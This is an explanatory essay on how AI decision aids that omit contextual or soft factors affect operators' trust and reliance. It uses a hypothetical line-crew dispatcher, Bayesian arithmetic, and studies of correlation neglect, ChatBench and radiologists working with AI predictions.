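# How AI decision aids that omit contextual information affect operator trust and reliance

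## What a decision aid leaves out, and why it matters to the operator

A decision aid is software that gives a score, warning, plan or recommendation to an operator, who makes the final decision. The operator may be a pilot, doctor, judge or dispatcher. The aid computes its output from a limited set of facts, and the operator often has others, such as how a patient looks or what a caller said. The quality of the final decision depends largely on how closely the operator follows the aid when one of those other facts matters.

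In a hypothetical case, an electricity company sends crews to repair overhead lines, and a dispatcher decides whether each job goes ahead that night or waits until morning. The company's software gives every job a risk score based on the weather forecast and the equipment's age and inspection record, but it uses no information about the crew. One evening the score for a job is low, but the dispatcher has just spoken to the foreman, who is fourteen hours into his shift and twice lost track of what he was saying.

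The crew's fatigue is an omitted factor, meaning a fact that bears on the right decision but plays no part, or too simple a part, in the aid's output. It is also a soft factor, because it rests on judgement and is hard to record as data. The company could log hours on shift but would struggle to log when a tired worker loses track of the task. If the crew is so tired that the job ought to wait, the job is a critical case, meaning one in which the omitted factor changes the right decision and following the aid is a mistake. On most evenings the crew is rested and the omission does no harm, which is one reason it can go unnoticed for a long time.

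### Five ways for context to go missing

Some of what an operator knows is never recorded in a database. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) give the example of a child-abuse hotline, where the worker hears the caller but the risk model has only administrative records. They point out that what the worker perceives on a call is hard to put into structured data without losing the nuance that made it useful, so the gap is not simply an oversight by the designers.

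Other facts are stored in a database, but the model does not use them. For example, an algorithm may use EEG signals (the brain's electrical activity) to predict neurological recovery in patients who are comatose after cardiac arrest, but not the series of recorded test results that the doctor also has. This gap is easier to close, in principle, because the data already exist.

A decision aid can also oversimplify the information it uses. A flight-planning aid that treats a weather forecast as certain, for example, leaves out the chance that the forecast is wrong. An aid can oversimplify what it predicts, too. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes healthcare software that ranked patients for extra care by their predicted cost, as a stand-in for their need. In the United States, Black patients often cost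 considerably less than white patients with similar needs, so the ranking could put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. More input data would not fix this, because it would only make the model better at predicting cost.

In the fourth case, the reverse of the others, the aid uses the fact but the operator cannot tell. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, COMPAS's maker, Equivant, publishes little about how it works, and outside researchers have had to reconstruct the formula. A judge who does not know what went into the score may count a fact twice, for example by seeing a long criminal record beside a high score and raising the estimate again for a record that had already raised the score.

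Double counting can cancel the benefit of a decision aid. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines that benefit as the value of the information the aid adds to the person's own, minus a penalty for the person's mistakes in combining the two. In the model, when most of the aid's information duplicates the person's and the person overlooks this, it is better to leave the decision to the human alone or the AI alone than to a human with AI advice. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists made this mistake, treating their own information and the AI's predictions as statistically independent.

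Conversational assistants add a fifth case, in which the user has the fact but never types it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to work through at home, using either a chatbot or whatever they would normally use. When the researchers gave the chatbots the complete scenarios, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5%. The researchers also examined 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user supplied more later.

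Thirty conversations is a small sample, and the chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. Withheld information also explains only part of the drop. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, roughly 26 percentage points less often than when they were given the full scenario, partly because of their own misreadings. Users' final answers included a relevant condition about 34 points less often than the conversations did. Even a user who tells the assistant everything can fail to use a correct reply.

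### A notation for what each side has

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi set out a notation for judges and risk tools that carries over to other operators. Call the outcome Y: a new arrest in their case, an accident in the dispatcher's. The recorded features that go into the aid are X. Facts that affect the outcome and are not available to the model are unobservables, U, although the operator may observe them perfectly well. (Holstein and colleagues write Z for the same thing.) The third ingredient is noise, ε, which stands for cues that catch the operator's attention and carry little or no information about the outcome. The machine's prediction is then a function of X alone, and the human's prediction is a function of all three:

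Ŷ_M = f(X)

Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε)

Human operators have an advantage because they can observe U, but they are also exposed to noise, ε, through the same senses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a defendant's remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of U, and demeanour and fatigue as examples of noise. A cue counts as U if it helps predict the outcome once X is known, so its classification depends on the task. The line crew's fatigue is U because it changes the chance of an accident, while the dispatcher's own fatigue is noise because it doesn't change that chance, though it may well change her decision.

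In both cases, the operator still has to make a decision, written D, after seeing the prediction. A judge may weigh deterrence as well as risk, and the dispatcher may have to consider that a hospital at the far end of the line has no power. An operator can therefore have good reason not to follow an accurate score.

### Why an omission is not ordinary error

When an aid omits a factor, an operator who knows about it may be able to predict the resulting mistakes. Suppose a dispatch aid is right about 95 jobs in 100. If its five mistakes fall at random, the dispatcher can't tell which jobs they are, and overriding the aid on a hunch will usually make matters worse. If the aid ignores crew fatigue and its mistakes fall on the five jobs with exhausted crews, she can pick them out in advance, and the 95% figure is almost no help in deciding what to do tonight. Engineers call an aid brittle when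 it tends to give poor output in situations its designers did not model, and omitting a factor is one cause of brittleness.

The aid's stated confidence gives no warning either, because the aid computes that from X too. The best prediction anyone can make from X alone is an average over all the values that U might take:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, U = u) · P(U = u | X)

On a calm night with sound equipment, the score averages the low risk of the many rested crews with the higher risk of the few exhausted ones, so it can be exactly right on average but badly wrong for the crew on the telephone. The usual statistical check, calibration, will not detect this. For a court tool, a score is well calibrated if about 10% of the people given a 10% risk of reoffending go on to reoffend. A group can pass that test even if it includes people at much lower and much higher risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note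 that very few validation studies of court tools report even this check.

Past data may hide the problem further. Researchers speak of selective labels when an outcome is recorded only if somebody made a certain decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic result, which exists only if a doctor ordered the test. Suppose the electricity company's dispatchers have always held exhausted crews back. Its records will then contain hardly any accidents among exhausted crews, and an analyst who tests the score against those records will find little sign that leaving fatigue out of the score matters.

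When a decision aid errs because it omits a fact, the operator may know that fact and be able to correct the error, whereas she has no special remedy for random error. In the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better on average when given contextual information, meaning information that humans have and the AI lacks, but not when given the AI's predictions.

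An operator could add more when the tool's inputs leave more of the outcome unexplained. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of how well six pretrial risk tools separate people who reoffend or miss court from people who do not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73. Information the tools omit could explain much of the gap between those scores and 1, but not all of it, because some of what people do after release is chance, which no judge can predict.

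### Trust, reliance and workload

Most studies take their account of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an aid will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation where the person has something to lose. *Trust Us*, a later paper on definitions of trust, names this as one of the two that researchers cite most often. The other, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), treats trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us* connects the two by proposing that people form the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive.

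Lee and See describe trust as part of a sequence from belief to attitude to intention to behaviour. The dispatcher believes the score has been right all winter, feels confident in it, intends to follow it tonight, and releases the crew. Reliance is the last step, what the operator does with the aid's output. An override is a decision that departs from the aid's recommendation.

An operator's trust in an aid can differ from their reliance on it. They may trust an aid but have no time to consult it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that operators may also have to rely on an aid they distrust. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) describe an experiment in which people's trust ratings fell after the aid made errors, but their reliance fell by less. This was the only one of the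 six studies in their review that deliberately exposed people to errors, so the pattern needs more support. Some studies ask people how willing they would be to use the aid for later decisions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) calls this intended reliance and sensibly separates it from actual reliance, since it is self-reported.

Overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Older papers use the terms misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give an example of each. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. An aid that omits a factor can mislead a crew in much the same way as the ship's system did, even when it works exactly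 as its designers intended.

Both terms apply to single decisions, and a high rate of agreement with the aid is little evidence of either. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person who accepts everything from an accurate aid will perform well but is only complying. Appropriate reliance, as they use the term, requires telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly.

An operator's calibration is the match, case by case, between how far the operator trusts or follows an aid and how far the aid deserves it. Individual cases matter because omitting information can make an aid less reliable in some cases than in others. Lee and See use calibration for the general match between trust and an aid's capability, and resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A dispatcher whose trust fits the aid's average record has good calibration in their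 sense. But if the aid omits crew fatigue and she trusts it equally with rested and exhausted crews, her resolution is poor, and she will go wrong in the cases where fatigue matters.

Workload is the mental effort and time pressure of the task, which researchers often measure with a questionnaire called the NASA-TLX. Lee and See list it among the influences on behaviour that are separate from trust, so a tired or hurried operator may follow an aid without trusting it more. Workload also matters because U often takes effort to obtain. The dispatcher learned of the foreman's fatigue by ringing him. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a decision maker who receives AI advice first and then chooses what else to find out, when finding out takes effort or money. In the model, the advice can make her decisions better or worse because it changes what she goes on to learn. After seeing a low score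 early in the evening, a busy dispatcher might decide that the call was not worth making, and then nobody at the company would know about the foreman's fatigue.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Suppose the operator does phone the foreman. She can still dismiss what she hears because the score is low and the software has a good record, and so discard a U, meaning relevant information the software lacks. On another night she can make the opposite mistake and treat noise as a U. The foreman sounds flat only because he is bored, but she holds back a crew that is fit to work, and a village spends the night without power. Soft factors such as tone of voice invite both mistakes because she can't tell from the tone alone whether it is a U or noise.

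The same person can easily make both. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions in front of them. Its authors expected people to take a weighted average of the two predictions:

final prediction = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction

On this account, the problem is that people keep the weight w constant whether or not they have valuable private information. Participants did tend to use a constant weight. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when they had important information to add and not closely enough when they had none, which raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%.

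Guessing product demand online differs greatly from dispatching, so the exact percentages will not carry over, but the mechanism probably will. A dispatcher who always gives the score 70% of the weight will give far too little weight to the foreman's exhaustion, and will still give 30% to her mood on a night when she has learned nothing new. If her manager tells her to rely on the software less, she will give the score less weight on every job. That would help on the night of the fourteen-hour shift but do harm on all the nights when she has only a hunch that the score is wrong.

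## Working out how much a missing factor should change the decision

Judging whether the dispatcher followed the score too closely requires knowing how closely she should have followed it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives an answer for each job. The aid's score is the starting point, the omitted factor is the new evidence, and the rule determines the size of the revision.

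### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9. Let Y mean that the job goes wrong, X the features the aid uses, and u what the operator has observed. Then:

P(Y | X, u) / P(not Y | X, u) = [P(Y | X) / P(not Y | X)] × [P(u | Y, X) / P(u | not Y, X)]

The first bracket on the right is the aid's probability, converted to odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the observation's frequency among jobs that go wrong divided by its frequency among jobs that go well, comparing only jobs with the same X. A ratio above 1 raises the estimated risk and a ratio below 1 lowers it. Pure noise has a ratio of 1, so it should not change the estimate.

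Suppose the aid gives tonight's job a 10% risk and the company cancels any job above 20%. The dispatcher has found that the crew is exhausted, and exhaustion is three times as common among jobs that go wrong. She can work out the new risk in three steps:

1. Turn the score into odds: 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111.
2. Multiply by the likelihood ratio: 0.111 × 3 = 0.333.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability: 0.333 / 1.333 = 0.25.

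The risk is 25%, so she should cancel. This is a critical case, and sending the crew out because the score is low would be overreliance.

Counting jobs gives the same result. Out of 1,000 jobs with a 10% score, 100 go wrong and 900 go well. Suppose exhausted crews worked on 30 of the 100 jobs that went wrong (30%) and 90 of the 900 that went well (10%). Exhausted crews then worked on 120 jobs, of which 30, or 25%, went wrong. Rested crews worked on the other 880, of which 70, or about 8%, went wrong. So if a phone call to the foreman shows that the crew is rested, the risk estimate should fall slightly, from 10% to about 8%.

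The dispatcher can also run the sum backwards. A 20% risk means odds of 0.25, and 0.25 divided by 0.111 is 2.25. With a score of 10%, any observation with a ratio above 2.25 should stop the job, and anything weaker should not. The ratio she needs depends heavily on the score:

| Aid's score | Ratio needed to reach 20% | Risk if the ratio is 3 | Risk if the ratio is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.25 | 6% | 3% |
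| 5% | 4.75 | 14% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.25 | 25% | 14% |
| 15% | 1.42 | 35% | 21% |

The foreman's exhaustion is a reason to cancel when the score is 10% but not when it is 5%. An operator who knows an important fact therefore still needs the score, and it may take both to justify acting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a very rare disease that a doctor should treat only above a certain probability. The doctor's bedside observations and the AI's reading of the records may each be too little to reach that probability alone, but together they could be enough.

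### What the aid has already counted

The likelihood ratio has to compare jobs with the same X. Suppose the aid has no information about fatigue but does use night shifts, when fatigue is more common. Night jobs also go wrong more often for other reasons, such as darkness. Across all jobs, then, exhaustion is three times as common among those that go wrong partly because so many of them happen at night. The aid has already raised the score for night jobs, so using the ratio of three would count part of their risk twice.

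The dispatcher should therefore compare night jobs only with other night jobs. Suppose that of 1,000 night jobs with a 10% score, exhausted crews worked on 60 of the 100 that went wrong and 360 of the 900 that went well. Those shares are 60% and 40%, so the ratio is only 1.5. Of the 420 jobs with exhausted crews, 60 went wrong, so the risk is about 14% and the job should go ahead. If she multiplied by 3, she would cancel it, which would be underreliance even though everything she had noticed about the foreman was true.

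An operator therefore has to know what the aid has already counted, and a list of inputs that doesn't include "fatigue" may not be enough. The dispatcher needs to ask about anything that goes along with fatigue, such as night work, logged hours or the number of jobs the crew has done that week. (Showing operators which features the model uses is one remedy, and a later section examines it.)

Operators can also double count within their own evidence. If the foreman's long shift and his lapses of attention each have a ratio of 2, multiplying them to get 4 would overstate the evidence, because a man fourteen hours into a shift is more likely to lose track whether or not the job will go wrong. Once the operator has counted the long shift, the lapses add less than they would alone.

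### Correlation neglect and the MIT framework

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. A person treats two pieces of evidence as independent when they rest partly on the same facts.

Suppose 10% of jobs of a certain kind go wrong. Before looking at the aid, the dispatcher puts tonight's risk at 25%, and then finds that the aid's score is also 25%. Each estimate reflects evidence that triples the odds, from 1/9 to 1/3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds triple twice, to 1, and the risk is 50%. If both come from the same storm warning, the odds triple only once and the risk stays at 25%. She sees the same two numbers in both cases, so she can't tell from their agreement alone which risk is right.

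A group based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has modeled this problem. *A Bayesian Framework* (February 2026) presented an early version of the model. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), presents a fuller version, adding a measure of trust and a test on real data. MIT announced the fuller version on 30 November 2026 in Zewe's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*.

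In the model, a worker chooses between two answers that are equally likely at the outset. The evidence comes in small units called cues, some of which the worker holds and some of which the AI holds. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the worker holds too. If λ is 0.5, half of the AI's evidence is new to her. Each side's cues add up to a log-likelihood ratio, ℓ, the logarithm of the kind of ratio used above. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the worker can combine the evidence in a weighted sum:

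ℓ = w_H ℓ_H + w_A ℓ_A

H stands for the human and A for the AI. The worker chooses one answer if the total is positive and the other if it is negative.

The worker's weights depend on two traits. Awareness, α, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the overlap she recognises. Trust, β, multiplies the weight she gives the AI's evidence, and a β of 1 means she neither discounts nor inflates it. A perfectly rational worker scores 1 on both. If she and the AI are equally capable, she weights her own evidence and the AI's by 1/(1 + λ) each. This weight falls from 1 with no overlap, where she adds all the evidence in full, to ½ with complete overlap, where she counts the common evidence once. A worker with no awareness uses ℓ_H + βℓ_A however large the overlap is.

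On average, AI advice never makes a rational worker's decisions worse, but it can harm a worker with no awareness. Kong and colleagues show that this happens when the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2 (one half at full trust) and the AI is too weak for its new information to make up for the double counting. Under these conditions, a somewhat more capable AI can make her decisions worse, because it gives her more evidence to count twice.

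However, the harm can be quite small. One example is a worker who is right 76% of the time on her own, already has 90% of the AI's cues, trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap. By the paper's formulas, the AI that would harm her most is right about 65% of the time, and it lowers her accuracy only to about 75%. Double counting often makes her overconfident without changing her answer. Overconfidence would matter more to the dispatcher, who has to judge whether a risk is above 20%, than to somebody choosing the likelier of two answers.

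Lower trust protects such a worker against redundant advice from a weak AI, but it also makes her underuse good advice from a strong one. The best level of trust therefore depends on how strong the AI is and how much its information overlaps with hers, and it is not always 1.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that the cues follow bell curves and are independent of one another once the right answer is fixed, that the worker knows how capable she and the AI are, and that the AI's message conveys all of its evidence. The main analysis also starts from even odds, although an appendix extends it. Fatigue and night work would not qualify as independent cues, because tired crews are more common at night whatever happens on the job. An analyst would need a way to represent what the two have in common as shared evidence.

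### Where the 2.6 points come from

Kong and colleagues tested the framework on ChatBench, an existing dataset in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker was randomly assigned to GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Workers answered, rated their confidence, saw the AI's response, and then gave a final answer. The researchers could use 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 of the workers.

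AI assistance raised workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, so human involvement lowered accuracy on average. Workers with Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate of β was 0.285, meaning workers gave the AI's evidence just over a quarter of the weight they should have.

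The gain of 2.6 percentage points in joint performance that Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) attributed to adjusting trust came from a simulation, not from a change in any worker's trust. The researchers took the questions on which a worker's first answer differed from the AI's and replaced the worker's final choice with that of a simulated rule. The rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be correct, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. It sided with GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%.

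With Llama, the same rule made the results 1.4 points worse. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the rule using only two numbers, whereas the workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning. On that explanation, the factor missing from the rule mattered more with this weaker AI than better-calibrated trust did.

The estimate of trust has a related weakness. The researchers measured the AI's evidence by how often it got a question right in up to 50 attempts, but the workers saw the AI's response without that record. Some of the apparent undertrust may therefore come from workers not knowing how accurate the AI was on that question, and showing them its record might help more than urging them to trust it.

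The study is a weak test of double counting. The data show that workers did not ignore overlap completely, but there was too little overlap to show how much of it they recognised. It was about 0.13 for Llama and 0.07 for GPT-4o, and only about 0.20 in mathematics, the subject with the most. With trust at 0.285, the formula predicts harm only when the overlap exceeds roughly 0.86, so the study did not test the framework's main warning, that redundant advice can leave people worse off than no advice. The closest evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues' study, in which radiologists treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information and also gave them too little weight.

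Exam questions also differ from the dispatcher's job because they include nothing like the foreman's voice, which only she can hear. Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to high-stakes fields such as medicine.

### Why one weight produces both mistakes

Workers in the ChatBench data used the strong AI's advice in much the same way as the weak AI's. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong describe a similar rigidity from one case to the next, which they call naïve advice weighting. This is the constant weighting described in the previous section.

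A little algebra shows why this leads to overreliance and underreliance in the same person. Let a be the algorithm's prediction, and suppose that it is right except for one private fact, which changes the true answer by u. The operator knows u, but she reads the other facts less well than the algorithm does and makes an error e. Her own prediction is then a + e + u. If she gives the algorithm a weight of w, she ends up with:

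w·a + (1 − w)(a + e + u) = a + (1 − w)e + (1 − w)u

The right answer is a + u. She has let in part of her own error and thrown away part of her private information.

Suppose a shop manager combines an algorithm's sales forecast with her own, giving the algorithm's a weight of 0.7. On an ordinary day, the algorithm correctly predicts 100 units and she predicts 80, so her final forecast is 94. On the day of a street festival that will add 50 sales, the algorithm has no data on the festival and still predicts 100. Her own forecast is again 20 too low, at 130, so her final forecast is 109 when the right answer is 150. Cutting the algorithm's weight to 0.3 would improve her festival forecast to 121 but worsen her ordinary-day forecast to 86, so no single weight is right for both days.

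The problem is that a prediction is a single number. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), a statistical paper, makes the same point about averaging forecasts. Any weight given to a forecast applies to both its shared and its private information, and the person averaging the forecasts can't separate the two.

The dispatcher can make both mistakes in the same week. On Monday the score is 10% and the crew is exhausted, and she correctly puts the risk at 25%. She averages the two numbers, giving the score a weight of 0.7, and gets 14.5%, so she sends the crew out. On Thursday the score is again 10% and she has learned nothing new, but she feels uneasy and guesses 50%. The average is now 22%, so she cancels. Using the same weight both times led her to rely on the score too much on Monday and too little on Thursday.

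The remedy is to stop averaging and instead, in the algebra above, start from a and add u. In their third experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tried to get participants to do this by using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction. This reduced prediction error by 34%. In their second experiment, telling people which features the algorithm used had reduced it by 25%.

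Bayes' rule has the same structure. The operator starts with the aid's number and adjusts it only for information that only she has. Both methods assume that the aid handles its own inputs well. If the score rests on an inspection record that the dispatcher knows is false, a small adjustment for fatigue will not correct the score.

### Where the standard is hard to apply

The dispatcher will probably never know that her ratio is 3. To estimate it, the company would have to record before each job whether the crew was exhausted, and compare jobs that had the same score. Soft factors are hard to record, and the selective labels problem arises again if dispatchers hold back the worst crews. If investigators ask about fatigue only after accidents, the ratio could look too high, because nobody will have recorded tiredness on the jobs that went well.

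The break-even ratio can help her even without an exact figure. At a score of 10%, she only has to judge whether signs like the foreman's are more than 2.25 times as common before bad jobs as before good ones. If she thinks the ratio is somewhere between 3 and 6, she should cancel. If she thinks it is between 1.5 and 3, the arithmetic doesn't settle the question, and it would be sensible to find out more, perhaps by talking to another member of the crew. In that range, it would be unfair to accuse her of overreliance or underreliance whichever way she decided.

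Many aids make this harder by hiding the probability. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the raw output of a court tool is a probability, which has to be converted into a category such as high or low risk before use. A "low" label might cover both a 5% job and a 15% job. The dispatcher would need a ratio of 4.75 to cancel the first but only 1.42 to cancel the second, and she couldn't tell from the label which she had. Even a percentage is a safe starting point only if the score is well calibrated.

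The 20% threshold raises a different kind of difficulty, because it is a judgement about costs. Let C be the harm if a job goes wrong and D the harm of cancelling a job that would have gone well. At a risk of p, cancelling is the better choice when p × C is greater than (1 − p) × D, or in odds:

p / (1 − p) > D / C

A threshold of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so the company is treating an accident as four times as bad as a needless cancellation. If a hospital at the end of the line has no power, a delay might be twice as harmful as usual. The threshold then rises to odds of 1 to 2, or 33%, and the exhausted crew's job, with its 25% risk of an accident, should go ahead. Someone who saw only the decision could not tell whether the dispatcher had ignored the foreman's condition or weighed it against the patients' needs.

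Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold for court tools normative rather than empirical, meaning that data alone can't settle it. A judge who agrees with a low risk score but imposes a prison term for deterrence or retribution has not necessarily underrelied on the tool.

Accuracy can be a poor measure of a good decision because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Kong and colleagues count the share of correct answers, which in effect sets the threshold at 50%. By that measure, the dispatcher should never cancel a job with a 25% risk. If her manager could run 100 of these cancelled jobs anyway, about 75 would go well. He might conclude that she was overriding the score too often, even though she was right to cancel every one under the company's own threshold.

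## Testing the same task with and without the missing context

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to work out what the dispatcher should have done about an exhausted crew, but not why she did something else. She may have sent the crew out because the low score reassured her, or she may have planned to send it anyway. An experiment can separate the two explanations by giving people the same jobs with and without the aid, and with and without the omitted factor.

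### Four groups and two kinds of case

Suppose researchers assign dispatchers at random to four groups. Two groups see the aid's score and two don't. Within each pair, one group also gets a note on the crew's condition. Everyone judges the same jobs from the same weather and equipment details. Most are ordinary cases, in which the crew's condition doesn't change the right decision, and the rest are critical cases. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

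| Group | Errors in ordinary cases | Errors in critical cases |
|---|---|---|
| No score, no note | 20% | 80% |
| No score, note | 20% | 10% |
| Score, no note | 10% | 90% |
| Score and note | 10% | 40% |

The group with neither the score nor the note shows how well people do from the job details alone. Adding only the note cuts errors in critical cases from 80% to 10%, so dispatchers can use what they know about a crew. When nobody knows about the fatigue, adding the score halves errors in ordinary cases but slightly increases them in critical ones. The group with both represents a dispatcher who has the score on her screen and has just phoned the foreman.

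The most useful comparison is between the two groups that have the note. Seeing the score raises their error rate in critical cases from 10% to 40%, even though they know about the fatigue that the aid omits. In ordinary cases, it lowers their error rate by 10 percentage points.

A researcher who ran only the last group would see dispatchers get 40% of critical cases wrong and might well blame the aid. But if dispatchers with the note and no score had also got 40% wrong, perhaps because they underestimate what fatigue does to people, the aid would have made no difference to the error rate. Researchers need an unaided group to tell these situations apart. The experiment by Holstein and colleagues lacked one, since all 664 participants saw a model's prediction of each house's price before giving their own. Their predictions were more accurate than the model's in every condition, but the study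 can't show whether seeing the model's price made them more or less accurate.

The four groups measure the effect of an aid that omits a factor, but they can't isolate the effect of the omission because the score leaves out fatigue in both groups that see it. Isolating it takes a fifth group, which gets the note and a score that counts fatigue. If this group made errors in 8% of critical cases, the omission would account for the difference between 8% and 40%. An experiment described in the University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* makes a similar comparison using teams instead of single operators. Some teams have no AI, some have an AI with all the relevant information, and some have an AI with only part of it.

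### No direct test of soft factors yet

No experiment published by October 2026 appears to have compared an aid with and without soft factors while measuring trust, workload and reliance together. The closest is *Explainability in Human-AI Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, which studied how healthcare professionals forecast the length of operations. The AI had the same information as the professional in two of the four conditions and less in the other two, and one condition in each pair added explanations of the AI's predictions.

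Participants trusted the AI less when it had less information than they did, as they should. Explanations raised trust in both settings, but the extra trust did not consistently lead to better forecasts. That is a little worrying when an aid omits context, because an explanation doesn't give the AI the missing information. All four conditions included AI predictions, so the experiment can't show whether the AI made anyone's forecasts worse than having no AI.

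*Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* describes an experiment in which researchers gave participants some of the information that an AI recommender used, and varied both how much they received and how reliable the recommender was. Sharing this information improved performance, brought trust closer to what the recommender deserved and reduced overreliance. But these participants were checking the AI's work against its own inputs. The foreman's condition isn't among the inputs to the dispatcher's AI, so she could check every input and find nothing wrong.

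Two other experiments varied both the AI's advice and the human's private information. Neither reports trust or workload as a main result, and neither used a factor as hard to measure as fatigue, but both show the effect on accuracy.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Agarwal and colleagues ran the larger of the two studies, with 227 professional radiologists and the cases of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image.

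The patient's history can matter a good deal in this task. An opaque patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is a likely explanation if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. The AI has the X-ray but no information about whether the patient has a cough.

For each possible abnormality, the radiologists used a slider to give its probability and then said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai set the correct answers by assessing every patient using the X-ray and history. An abnormality counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%. The main results cover two broad categories, lung opacities and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

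Radiologists are expensive, so the researchers had each one work in all four conditions. They arranged this in three ways:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

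The two-week gaps were meant to make the radiologists forget the AI's earlier predictions, and this seems to have worked. Their estimates moved towards the AI's when its prediction was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in a previous session.

Seeing the patient's history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4.0% closer to the panel's answers on average, a change of roughly 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing the AI's predictions produced no significant average improvement, although the AI on its own was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did take the AI's predictions into account, since seeing them moved their own probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's and made them work about 4% slower.

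The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when they showed an abnormality was almost certainly absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but harmed the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was there. Presumably an uncertain prediction moved some of them away from a correct "no".

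To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two weights. Leaving out the error term, it is:

log(final odds) = b × (AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from own evidence)

A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to her. In the best-fitting model, radiologists make both of the mistakes described earlier, underweighting (d is close to 1 and b is lower) and correlation neglect.

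Correlation neglect is needed to explain the harm. A radiologist who only underweights the AI's prediction adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but not far enough, so any decision she changes improves. If she counts the same shadow on the X-ray twice, once in her own reading and once through the AI's prediction, she can adjust too far and make a worse decision.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also finds underweighting among its participants. Its re-analysis of the radiology data gives suggestive support for two of its other findings on how people update. Underweighting also fits older research on advice. Fügener and Schiffels (2021) summarise that research in *Human-AI Collaboration in Surgery Planning*, saying that people place too much weight on their own estimates.

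The interaction between the two treatments is the most relevant result for omitted context. If seeing the AI's predictions had led radiologists to neglect the patient's history, the history would have helped them less when the AI was present. The researchers found no statistically detectable change in how much it helped. This is mildly reassuring, but the benefit of history was small to begin with, so even losing a good part of it would be hard to detect. The result is also an average over all patients, and the history probably changed the right diagnosis for only some of them. Radiologists might have followed the AI too closely in those few cases without moving the average much.

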